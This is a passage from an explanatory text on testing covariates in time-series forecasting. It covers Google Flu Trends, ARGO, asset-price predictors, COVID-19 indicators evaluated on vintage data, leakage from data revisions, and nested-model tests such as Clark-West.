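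The revised version's estimates were instead too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. They exceeded the CDC's figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and, at one point in the following season, by more than 100%.

The CDC's own past figures gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends. Over the test period, Google Flu Trends missed by 0.486 percentage points on average, while a model that used only earlier CDC figures and the time of year missed by 0.311. Even CDC data three weeks old were more accurate than the searches. Combining the CDC data with Google Flu Trends and correcting for Google's recent errors reduced the average miss to 0.232, a quarter less than with the lagged CDC data alone. The search data therefore contained useful information once their bias was corrected.

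Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, trace the errors partly to changes in Google's search algorithm and partly to the engineers' decision to leave out past CDC reports and seasonality. Google was suggesting related searches by mid-2011 and listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough by early 2012. Both changes could plausibly have led people to make more flu-related searches even if no more of them were ill. If so, the covariate's measurement had changed, much like the laboratory's readings in the example above.

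Alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, which many people blamed instead, may have contributed, but it can't explain errors that began more than a year earlier. Whatever the cause, the errors were similar from one week to the next and varied with the season, so a model with lags of the CDC series could have corrected much of the error.

### ARGO

A year later, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, put the lags back. ARGO is a large ARX model:

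yₜ = c + α₁yₜ₋₁ + … + α₅₂yₜ₋₅₂ + β₁x₁ₜ + … + β₁₀₀x₁₀₀ₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is a transformed version of the CDC's figure for week t, and the xs are the log volumes of 100 search terms. The 52 lags let the model use the levels from last week and from the same season a year earlier.

Yang and colleagues refitted their model, ARGO, every week to a rolling window of the latest 104 weeks, so the coefficients could follow changes in how people search. But the model has more coefficients than the window has weeks, so ordinary least squares cannot estimate them. The researchers therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most of them to exactly zero. On average, ARGO used 14 of the 100 search terms a week.

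They ran ARGO on past data from March 2009 to July 2015. They refitted the AR(3) model, with and without the Google Flu Trends estimate as a covariate, on the same two-year window as ARGO. The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of the naive forecast.

| Period | Google Flu Trends | AR(3) | AR(3) with Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
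| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Whole period | 2.22 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

In the middle columns, adding Google Flu Trends to the AR(3) model lowered the error by 29% in the pandemic and 24% in 2010–11, but raised it by 31% in 2011–12 and 7% in 2012–13. Refitting every week on a two-year window did not prevent this. A window that long still contains mostly old data when the relationship changes, and because the search terms are combined into a single covariate, the model cannot drop only the ones whose relationship to the target has changed.

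ARGO can change the weight on each term. At the start of the pandemic it underestimated the outbreak, because the CDC's past figures pulled its estimate toward the usual level for spring. A week later it had moved some of the weight from those past figures to the searches. When a surge of searches caused errors in all the search-based models in the 2012–13 season, ARGO missed the peak by one week and Google Flu Trends by about four.

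Over the whole period, ARGO's mean squared error was less than half that of the AR(3) model. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the searches, because ARGO also had 49 more lags. Yang and colleagues do not report results for ARGO with its 52 lags and no search terms, which would be a fairer comparison. But the searches probably did help, because the very low error in 2013–14 is hard to explain from past figures alone.

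ARGO also depends on Google's data staying comparable over time. The figures on the public Google Trends site change from week to week, even for past searches. Yang and colleagues downloaded data for the same terms on 25 days in April 2015 and got 25 somewhat different sets of estimates, but ARGO still did better than the other methods on average.

### Asset prices as economic predictors

A single covariate could fail by chance, so it helps to test many. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested asset prices such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. Asset prices should be good covariates because they reflect investors' expectations. The study used up to 43 predictors in each of seven large economies, with data from 1959 to 1999. Stock and Watson added one predictor at a time to an AR model and refitted it at each date on all the data available by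 then. They then compared its forecasts for the year ahead with those of the AR model alone.

The table shows how many of the 211 combinations of asset price, country and target beat the AR model.

| Target | 1971–84 | 1985–99 | Both periods | Expected by chance in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 25% | 36% | 6% | 9% |
| Output growth | 31% | 26% | 10% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the first two, which is the share of predictors that would succeed in both periods if success in one were independent of success in the other. The actual shares are close to this. For inflation, about a quarter of the predictors that succeeded in the first period succeeded again, compared with almost 40% of those that had failed. Choosing the predictors that succeeded in 1971–84 would have worked no better afterward than choosing asset prices at random.

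Predictors that were significant in the usual statistical test, Granger causality, were no more likely than the others to beat the AR model in both periods. Among all the predictors Stock and Watson tried, including some that were not asset prices, 40% of those for inflation and 44% of those for output were significant in this test on the whole sample. Only 9% and 12%, respectively, beat the AR model in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead.

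Estimation noise alone can't account for this instability. Stock and Watson simulated economies with stable coefficients fitted to the real data and measured how much each predictor's relative MSFE changed between the two periods. The middle half of the changes covered a range almost three times as wide in the real data as in the simulations.

The most striking case is the US term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. When the central bank tightens policy, the spread narrows, and the economy often slows afterward. Adding the spread to the AR model cut the MSFE for output growth by 52% in the first period but raised it by 151% in the second.

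Most of that reversal came from the AR model, whose root mean squared error fell from 3.19 to 1.31 percentage points because US growth became much steadier in the mid-1980s. The MSFE of the model with the spread, calculated from the published ratios, hardly changed, going from about 4.9 to 4.3. A plausible explanation is that this model's estimate of how strongly growth responded to the spread came from two turbulent decades, so it kept forecasting swings that no longer occurred.

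### Covariates outside their past range

A relationship can also seem to change when the covariates take values that the data never covered. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 37,665 forecasting tasks from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task's history contains one or more temporary changes in the covariates, such as a cut in the number of processor cores. The model must forecast the target during one more such change, given the covariates' future values. In "Replay" tasks this change repeats an earlier one, and in "Novel" tasks it moves the covariates beyond anything in the history.

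The researchers imposed the relationships themselves, so they knew the relationships stayed the same. Forecasts still got much worse in the Novel tasks. The table shows skill relative to the naive forecast for Novel tasks with one and five covariates.

| Model | One covariate | Five covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 12.1% | −49.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 19% |

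In the Replay tasks, the number of covariates made no clear difference. In the Novel tasks, the foundation model t0-gamma had the best result with five covariates, at 27%.

Part of the problem is that many relationships are curved. If a computer has half as many cores, the load on each one doubles, and with a quarter as many it quadruples. A straight line through those two points implies that with a twentieth of the cores the load would be 5.6 times as high, when it would actually be 20 times as high. Each additional covariate with a curved effect can add a similar error.

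The effects are also hard to separate because, in each event, all the covariates push the target in the same direction at the same time. After one or two such events, a regression can estimate the covariates' combined effect but not how much each contributed. The combined effect is enough to forecast a repeat of the same event, but forecasting a new combination requires the separate effects. The skill of linear regression in Novel tasks rose from −27% with one past event to 9% with 64.

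The test is harsher than most forecasting problems, because a covariate that had reached eight times its normal value in the past could reach 13 to 20 times that value in the new event. The regression also had no lags of the target, so its negative skill doesn't show that an ARX model would do as badly. The results apply most directly to planned changes, such as a price cut much deeper than any before, because the forecaster chooses a value outside the range of the data.

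### Shorter windows and their cost

Discarding old data, as ARGO does, helps a model adapt to a changing coefficient but increases estimation noise. Suppose β was 0.3 for 300 periods and has had a new value for the last 100. The table gives the approximate percentage by which each approach raises the MSFE above its minimum, with σ² = v = 1.

| True β now | All 400 periods | Last 100 | Last 25 | Leave x out |
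|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no change) | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 5.3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 20.5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

When the change is small, using all the data is best even though most of them are out of date. The 100-period window protects well against a large change, but here it happens to start exactly when the change occurred. If β had fallen to 0 only ten periods ago, the same window would raise the MSFE by 8.3%, barely less than the 8.8% from using all the data, because too few new data would have arrived for the window to help much.

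A short window also reduces accuracy more when there are more covariates. With 20 covariates, cutting the sample from 400 periods to 100 raises the MSFE due to estimation noise from about 5% to 25%.

This may be why the evidence on windows is mixed. Stock and Watson report that shorter samples and time-varying coefficients have not produced useful forecasts for small models of the postwar US economy. These methods reduce bias but increase variance, so the MSFE often rises. Ten years of quarterly data contain only 40 observations. ARGO had 104 weekly observations, a strong penalty on its coefficients and a covariate that had gone badly wrong, all of which favor a short window.

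Refitting works faster against the useless covariate that jumps. One observation 10 standard deviations from the mean contains about as much information on the coefficient as the 100 ordinary ones before it. The expected damage falls from 1 to about 0.5 after one refit and to about 0.2 after four. Refitting works poorly if a useful covariate jumps because of a new measurement method. In that case x rises and y doesn't, so refitting shrinks a coefficient that was correct. If the forecaster knows the date of the change, she can add an indicator that is 1 from then on, which absorbs the jump but adds one more coefficient to estimate.

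### Falling back on the AR model

A forecaster can also run an AR model alongside the covariate model and switch to it when the covariate model starts doing worse. This would have worked for Google Flu Trends, whose errors were in the same direction for two years. It is less promising for the asset prices, because how well they forecast over 14 years was almost no help in predicting how well they would forecast over the next 15. Stock and Watson did not test whether a shorter record would have been a better guide.

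Giacomini (2015), in *Economic theory and forecasting*, calls this kind of instability one of the biggest enemies of forecasting and suggests using theory to look for relationships that should stay stable. A covariate that affects the target through a known physical process, as cloud cover affects solar power, is probably safer than one chosen for its correlation. In economics, though, the same review finds that using theory to choose predictors has not clearly improved forecasts.

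Averaging is simpler and requires no judgment about which relationship will last. An equal average of the AR and ARX forecasts halves the effect of the jumping covariate on the forecast, so the damage falls from 1 to 0.25. Averaging over many covariates reduces the damage further, as long as they don't all fail together. Stock and Watson averaged the forecasts from all their single-predictor models after dropping the highest and the lowest. For consumer price inflation, this average beat the AR model in 41 of 42 combinations of country, period and horizon and tied in the other.

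For US output growth a year ahead, the average of the asset-price forecasts had an MSFE 24% below the AR model's in the first period and 1% above it in the second. The MSFE using the term spread alone was 52% below the AR model's and then 151% above it. Averaging would therefore have given up more than half of the term spread's gain in the first period but avoided nearly all of its loss in the second.

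## Testing a covariate with the data available at the time

Hospitals, insurers and statistical offices often correct their figures for weeks after first publishing them. A researcher who tests a covariate a year later usually works with the corrected figures, but a forecaster at the time had only the original figures. Using the corrected figures can cause an error in the test as large as the benefit of a good covariate.

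McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) avoided most of this error in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* by reconstructing the data available on each forecast day. They tested whether any of five indicators improved an AR model's forecasts of reported COVID-19 cases in 306 US hospital regions, which are groups of counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals.

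### One autoregressive model and five indicators

The target y was the number of new cases a day per 100,000 people, averaged over seven days. The AR model forecast it a days ahead, for every a from 7 to 21, from the current average and those of one and two weeks earlier:

qτ(yₜ₊ₐ) = c + φ₀yₜ + φ₁yₜ₋₇ + φ₂yₜ₋₁₄

Here qτ is a quantile, the level that cases should stay below with probability τ. The researchers fitted the equation separately for seven values of τ, which gave them a median and three prediction intervals to score with the WIS. The ARX model added one indicator x with the same lags:

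qτ(yₜ₊ₐ) = c + φ₀yₜ + φ₁yₜ₋₇ + φ₂yₜ₋₁₄ + γ₀xₜ + γ₁xₜ₋₇ + γ₂xₜ₋₁₄

They refitted both models for every day from June 9 to December 31, 2020, using the latest 21 days of data. All 306 regions shared the same coefficients, so each fit had 306 × 21 = 6,426 observations. By the earlier formula, three extra coefficients would add about 0.05% to the MSFE. The actual increase was larger because 21 daily values of a seven-day average cover only about three separate weeks, and neighboring regions' epidemics move together. Pooling the regions still kept the increase small enough for a modest gain to show.

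| Indicator | Delay and revisions | Case forecasts compared with the AR model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of doctor visits with confirmed COVID-19, from claims handled by the company Change Healthcare | 3 to 5 days, then large but regular revisions | One of the two largest gains at short horizons |
| Share of doctor visits mainly for COVID-like symptoms, from other insurance claims | 3 to 5 days, then large but regular revisions | One of the two largest gains at short horizons |
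| Share of doctor visits mainly for COVID-like symptoms, from Change Healthcare claims | 3 to 5 days, then large but regular revisions | About the same |
| Share of people who know someone ill nearby, from a survey of Facebook users | 2 days, rarely revised | Smaller gain at short horizons, the largest at long ones |
| Google searches about loss of smell or taste | At least a week, no revisions expected | Smaller gain |

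Four of the five indicators improved the forecasts, and McDonald and colleagues call the gains clear but modest. The gains generally shrank as the horizon lengthened. Even the best models had a WIS only about 20% below that of a forecast that repeats the latest value, and about 10% below at the longest horizons.

The researchers also predicted "hotspots", regions where cases would grow by at least 25% in a week. The third indicator in the table predicted these nearly as well as the best ones. They suggest that its early figures were erratic, which hurts a forecast of case numbers more than a forecast of a probability, because a probability stays between 0 and 1.

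### Smaller gains when cases were rising

The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, the two indicators of COVID-like symptoms from insurance claims sometimes made the forecasts much worse than the AR model's. Only forecasts that used Google searches beat the AR model's on average in those periods.

A possible reason is that the indicators led cases more clearly when cases were falling than when they were rising. McDonald and colleagues scored how far each indicator led cases at each time and place, and compared these scores with the improvement in the WIS. The relationship was strongest when cases were falling and weakest when they were rising. This is unfortunate for hospitals, which need warning of a rise more than of a fall.

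The result for Google searches is also the least rigorously tested. Google began publishing these data only in September 2020, and always at least a week late. The researchers had no earlier versions, so they gave the model the final figures without delay. They argue that Google had no reason to revise the figures and could have released them sooner. But nobody forecasting in October 2020 had that day's searches, so the reported gain during upswings is probably larger than a forecaster would have achieved.

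The benefit of the indicators was less clear for whole states. McDonald and colleagues think this is because state figures are less noisy, which makes the AR model harder to improve on. In a small region, the latest case count is a rough measure of the epidemic, and an indicator helps partly by providing a second measurement to average with it. A state's count already averages many regions, so a second measurement helps less.

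### What revisions do to a test

A doctor may see a patient on September 25, but the claim can take days or weeks to reach the insurer's data. Suppose the share of visits for COVID-19 that day first appears as 4% and is later revised to 6%. If a model fitted to final figures forecasts 10 cases for each percentage point, it will forecast only 40 cases from the first figure, compared with 60 from the final one.

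If the first figure is always two-thirds of the final one, fitting a model to first figures gives a coefficient of 15 and a forecast of 60 again. Regular revisions like this do little harm if the forecaster has saved the first figures. Reported case counts are harder to deal with because health departments sometimes clear a backlog in a single day and correct the resulting spike weeks later.

The test needed a record of every version of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes the database that provided it. Each value is labeled with the day of the events it counts and the day the database issued it. To rebuild the data as of September 28, a researcher takes the latest value issued by that date for each earlier day.

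McDonald and colleagues tested their models on vintage data, meaning the data available on each forecast day. They then repeated the study with final data, which made the models look up to 10% more accurate. Seven days ahead, every model's WIS was at least 8% higher with vintage data than with final data, and the difference shrank at longer horizons. With final data, the two indicators of COVID-like symptoms performed about equally well, as expected of two measures of the same thing. With vintage data, the Change Healthcare indicator performed worse than the other because its revisions were larger.

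Their models probably still didn't make the best use of the claims data. By September 28, insurers had largely completed the figures for early September but not those for the last few days, so the models learned from more complete figures than they used to forecast. Reinhart and colleagues recommend fitting models to the initial versions of the figures instead. McDonald and colleagues also expect that estimating the final values first would improve the claims-based models.

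Final data can also hide a covariate's value. In the earlier example, the covariate was a noisy copy of this week's admissions, with a noise variance equal to a quarter of the variance of admissions. The copy was useless because the forecaster knew the true figure. Suppose instead that hospitals' first reports contain an independent error of the same size, which they correct within a week. The forecaster then has two noisy readings of the same number, and adding the copy lowers the one-week MSFE by about 8%, but a test on final data would show no gain.

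### An 11% gain that came mostly from revised data

A dispute over COVID-19 forecasts shows how easily hindsight can enter a test. Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that their AI system, which writes and improves forecasting programs, had beaten the CDC's combination of many teams' forecasts. The system's average WIS for hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the CDC combination's 29.1.

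The teams behind the CDC's forecasts used the figures available each week, while the AI system's forecasts were made later with revised figures. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much hospitals later revised the last figure available on the forecast date. In the table, a relative WIS below 1 means the AI system did better.

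| Later revision of the last figure | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The CDC's forecasts and the AI system's were equally accurate where the data were barely revised. The nine cases with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total difference in weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better). In those nine, the CDC's average WIS was 189 and the AI system's was 88.

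Bracher and Funk conclude that hindsight explains virtually the whole gain. The table is slightly less decisive, because the system also did 8% better where revisions were between 1% and 5%. But when they sorted cases by the size of the revision in admissions instead of as a percentage, the gain was only 2% in the roughly 60% of cases with revisions of ten admissions or fewer. So hindsight explains at least most of the gain.

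The next season, a modified version of the system submitted forecasts in real time and ranked first for all three diseases it covered. This suggests that the method was good, although the earlier test could not show it.

This was a comparison of forecasting systems, not a test of a covariate, but the same error could easily make a covariate appear to improve forecasts. An ARX model run on final data will often beat published AR forecasts issued in real time.

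How much revised data distorts a test depends on the size of the revisions. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) reran the UK Health Security Agency's models on revised hospital data. The average revision was 1.3% for COVID-19 and 4% for influenza, so testing on revised data would have distorted their results much less than it did in the US.

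Some researchers deliberately use final data as a best case. In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) forecast daily hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts up to 28 days ahead, with and without case counts. They tried 56 versions of each kind of model on forecasts from December 2020 to June 2021, then tested the best of each kind on the following year.

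Case counts arranged by report date made little difference to the forecasts. Counts arranged by test date gave the most accurate model in the first period and the least accurate in the second. In Massachusetts, that model was the best in 13 of 15 weeks around the winter of 2021–22 but badly wrong in the other two. On January 3, 2022, just before the peak of the Omicron wave, it forecast 1,559 admissions for January 31. The model without cases forecast 441, and the actual number was 198.

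Reich and colleagues reason that if case counts don't help even with final data, they would help less in real time. This doesn't always follow, as the example of the noisy copy shows, but it is reasonable here because the most recent test-date counts were the most incomplete.

A further problem is that time-series foundation models may have been trained on the revised figures for the test period. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) proposes a way to adapt Chronos-2 to data with several versions. It tests the method only on artificial data, finds no consistent benefit, and recommends a test on real vintages that also checks what data the model was trained on.

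### Replacing the indicator with noise

McDonald and colleagues worried that adding any predictor, whatever it contained, might steady the AR model's coefficients, much as shrinkage does. As a second safeguard, they replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history. These draws had the same typical values as the indicator but no connection to the current state of the epidemic.

These fake indicators gave essentially no improvement over the AR model, so the gains came from the information in the real ones. Shuffled covariates did improve t0-alpha's forecasts of German electricity prices, perhaps because they still showed the general level of demand. McDonald and colleagues drew at random from an indicator's whole past, so their draws probably carried little information about its present level.

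The noise check can't detect when a covariate improves forecasts only because its figures include later corrections. Replacing the covariate with noise removes the gain whether it came from those corrections or from information available at the time of the forecast. A test therefore also needs vintage data, meaning the figures as they were published at that time.

### When the better-informed model forecasts worse

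Suppose an AR model has an MSFE of 1.00 on new data and the ARX model has 1.02. The covariate could still be useful, because estimation noise can raise the ARX model's MSFE. This noise makes the ARX forecast differ from the AR forecast even when the covariate is useless, and the average squared gap between the two forecasts measures how much they differ.

If the covariate is useless, a gap of 0.05 adds only noise, so the ARX model should have an MSFE of about 1.05. Its MSFE was 1.02, lower than expected with a useless covariate.

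Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, turned this reasoning into a test. They subtract the average squared gap from the ARX model's error:

adjusted ARX error = 1.02 − 0.05 = 0.97

The adjusted error is 0.03 below the AR model's. To test whether 0.03 could be luck, the forecaster calculates this quantity for each forecast:

f = (AR error)² − [(ARX error)² − (AR forecast − ARX forecast)²]

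She then divides the average of f by its standard error and concludes that the covariate carries information if the result exceeds 1.645 at the 5% level or 1.282 at the 10% level. For forecasts more than one step ahead, the standard error must account for overlapping forecast errors.

A little algebra shows what f measures:

f = 2 × (AR error) × (ARX forecast − AR forecast)

It is positive when the AR forecast was too low and the ARX forecast was higher, or the AR forecast was too high and the ARX forecast was lower. A positive average means the covariate tends to move the forecast in the right direction, though possibly too far.

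In the example, it moves the forecast much too far. If the forecaster uses only a fraction w of the change that the covariate suggests, her MSFE is

1 − 0.03w + 0.05w²

This is 1.02 at w = 1, the full ARX forecast, and reaches its minimum of 0.9955 at w = 0.3. An equal average of the two models gives 0.9975, so it beats both, but only slightly.

A signal this weak is also hard to confirm. If we treat the AR errors as independent of the gaps, f has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so an average of 0.03 needs about 600 forecasts to be significant at the 5% level. With 100 forecasts, the test statistic would be only about 0.7.

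Without the adjustment, the test is so strict that it will miss many real effects. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations with useless covariates, in which a test at the 10% level should give a false alarm 10% of the time. The unadjusted test typically gave one less than 1% of the time, and the adjusted test about 8% of the time.

### Which comparison to use

A hospital choosing between the fitted models for next week's forecast should use the plain comparison of 1.00 with 1.02 and, in this example, keep the AR model. Clark and West's adjustment is for judging whether the covariate could improve forecasts once its coefficient is better estimated.

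An agency deciding whether to keep paying for wastewater samples should look at the adjusted comparison as well as the plain one. A covariate that passes only the adjusted comparison may become useful with a longer record, data pooled from other places, or a smaller weight. A covariate that fails both over enough forecasts is a better candidate for dropping.

A significant Clark–West test alone does not show that a covariate improves forecasts. This matters most in small samples, where the test's adjustment is largest.

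Clark and West designed their test for linear models fitted by least squares and scored by squared error, so it doesn't carry over directly to random forests or to the WIS. Data revisions can also cause false positives. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, studied revisions that remove random errors from the first figures. In their most extreme simulation, where the revisions varied about as much as the data, a standard comparison of nested models declared a useless covariate helpful in 21% to 32% of samples instead of 5%. Their corrected test reduced this to between 8% and 15%.

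Such revisions can also eliminate a real benefit. In two of their other simulations, the covariate had a true coefficient of 0.3, but the average gain from using it in real time was roughly zero. The loss comes from fitting a model to clean data and then forecasting from noisy data, as described earlier.

Clark and McCracken then forecast US inflation from 1970 to 2003 with the figures available each quarter. A model with GDP growth was slightly more accurate than an AR model one quarter ahead, and its advantage was clearer a year ahead. But it also used four lags of inflation while the AR model used two, so the improvement may not be due entirely to GDP growth.

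### What a test on new data adds

If the question is only whether a covariate's true coefficient is zero, holding back data for a test is wasteful. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, proved a close link between the two kinds of test. Suppose a forecaster fits both models to the first part of the data, then forecasts the rest one step at a time, refitting as she goes. For one covariate and errors of constant variance, the AR model's total squared error minus the ARX model's, divided by the noise variance, is approximately

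t²(all the data) − t²(first part) + ln(share of the data in the first part)

Here t is the covariate's ordinary t-statistic. In simulations with 200 observations, the two sides had correlations of about 0.93 to 0.98.

In a sample of 200 observations, with the first 100 in the first part, a covariate with a steady effect might have a t² of 4 after 100 observations and 8 after 200. The formula gives 8 − 4 − 0.69 = 3.3, so the ARX model lowers the MSFE over the 100 forecasts by about 3.3% of the noise variance. The formula subtracts the t² from the first half, although that half provides evidence for the covariate that is just as good as the evidence from the second.

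Hansen and Timmermann calculate that testing on the last quarter of the data instead of the last three-quarters loses as much power as discarding 42% of the sample.

A test on new data is still useful, because most forecasters need to know more than whether a coefficient is nonzero. It includes the forecast error that comes from estimating the coefficients, which the ordinary t-test leaves out. It also makes a false discovery less likely when a researcher has searched through many covariates.

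The same formula shows why testing this way helps with unstable covariates. Suppose an effect was strong in the first 100 observations, with t² = 8, and then vanished. Over all 200 observations t² would be about 4, still significant at the 5% level, so a test on the whole sample would lead us to include the covariate. But the formula gives 4 − 8 − 0.69 = −4.7, so the ARX model would have forecast nearly 5% worse than the AR model.

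When agencies revise their data, a test on the figures available at the time includes errors that a test on final figures misses. But a test period gives a fair test only once, because researchers who have seen the results may adjust their models to fit them. Reich and colleagues changed how they smoothed the case counts after seeing the results for their test year, because health departments had begun to report zeros at weekends. A forecaster at the time might well have made the same change, but the researchers acknowledge that it could have overfitted the models to the test data.

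### The model to beat

Even a test on vintage data needs a good AR model as its baseline. If a flat-line forecast has a WIS of 100, an AR model 85 and an ARX model 82, the ARX model is 18% better than the flat line but only 3.5% better than the AR model.

McDonald and colleagues gave their AR model the same lags, the same 21 days of training data and the same pooling as the ARX models. It was competitive with many of the leading models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. But they deliberately did not tune the number of lags, so a better AR model might have closed some of the gap with the ARX models.

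Recent work on respiratory diseases often lacks a comparison with a model that uses only past values. In the winter of 2025/26, Public Health Wales made 14-day forecasts of hospital admissions for respiratory infections from web searches, visits to a health website and laboratory tests. Wilmes, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Can Web Searches and PCR Tests Predict Hospital Admissions?*, report that the forecasts were generally accurate but less so at the start of the flu season. They suspect that news stories changed what people searched for. Some data were also unavailable while the forecasts were running, a problem that a test on a complete archive would miss. Because the researchers report no model based on past admissions alone, their results can't show whether the indicators helped.

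The closest recent counterpart to McDonald and colleagues' design comes from the same research group, Delphi. For the 2024–25 season, it built two nearly identical versions of a model of COVID-19 admissions, one of which also used emergency-department visits with the same lags. According to Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation*, adding those visits improved the score more than adding Google symptom searches or wastewater data did. The group also tried averaging the two versions with equal weights. In its *season summary 2025*, Delphi says it expects this averaging to help more for influenza than for COVID-19, because the two influenza models drew on more varied data.
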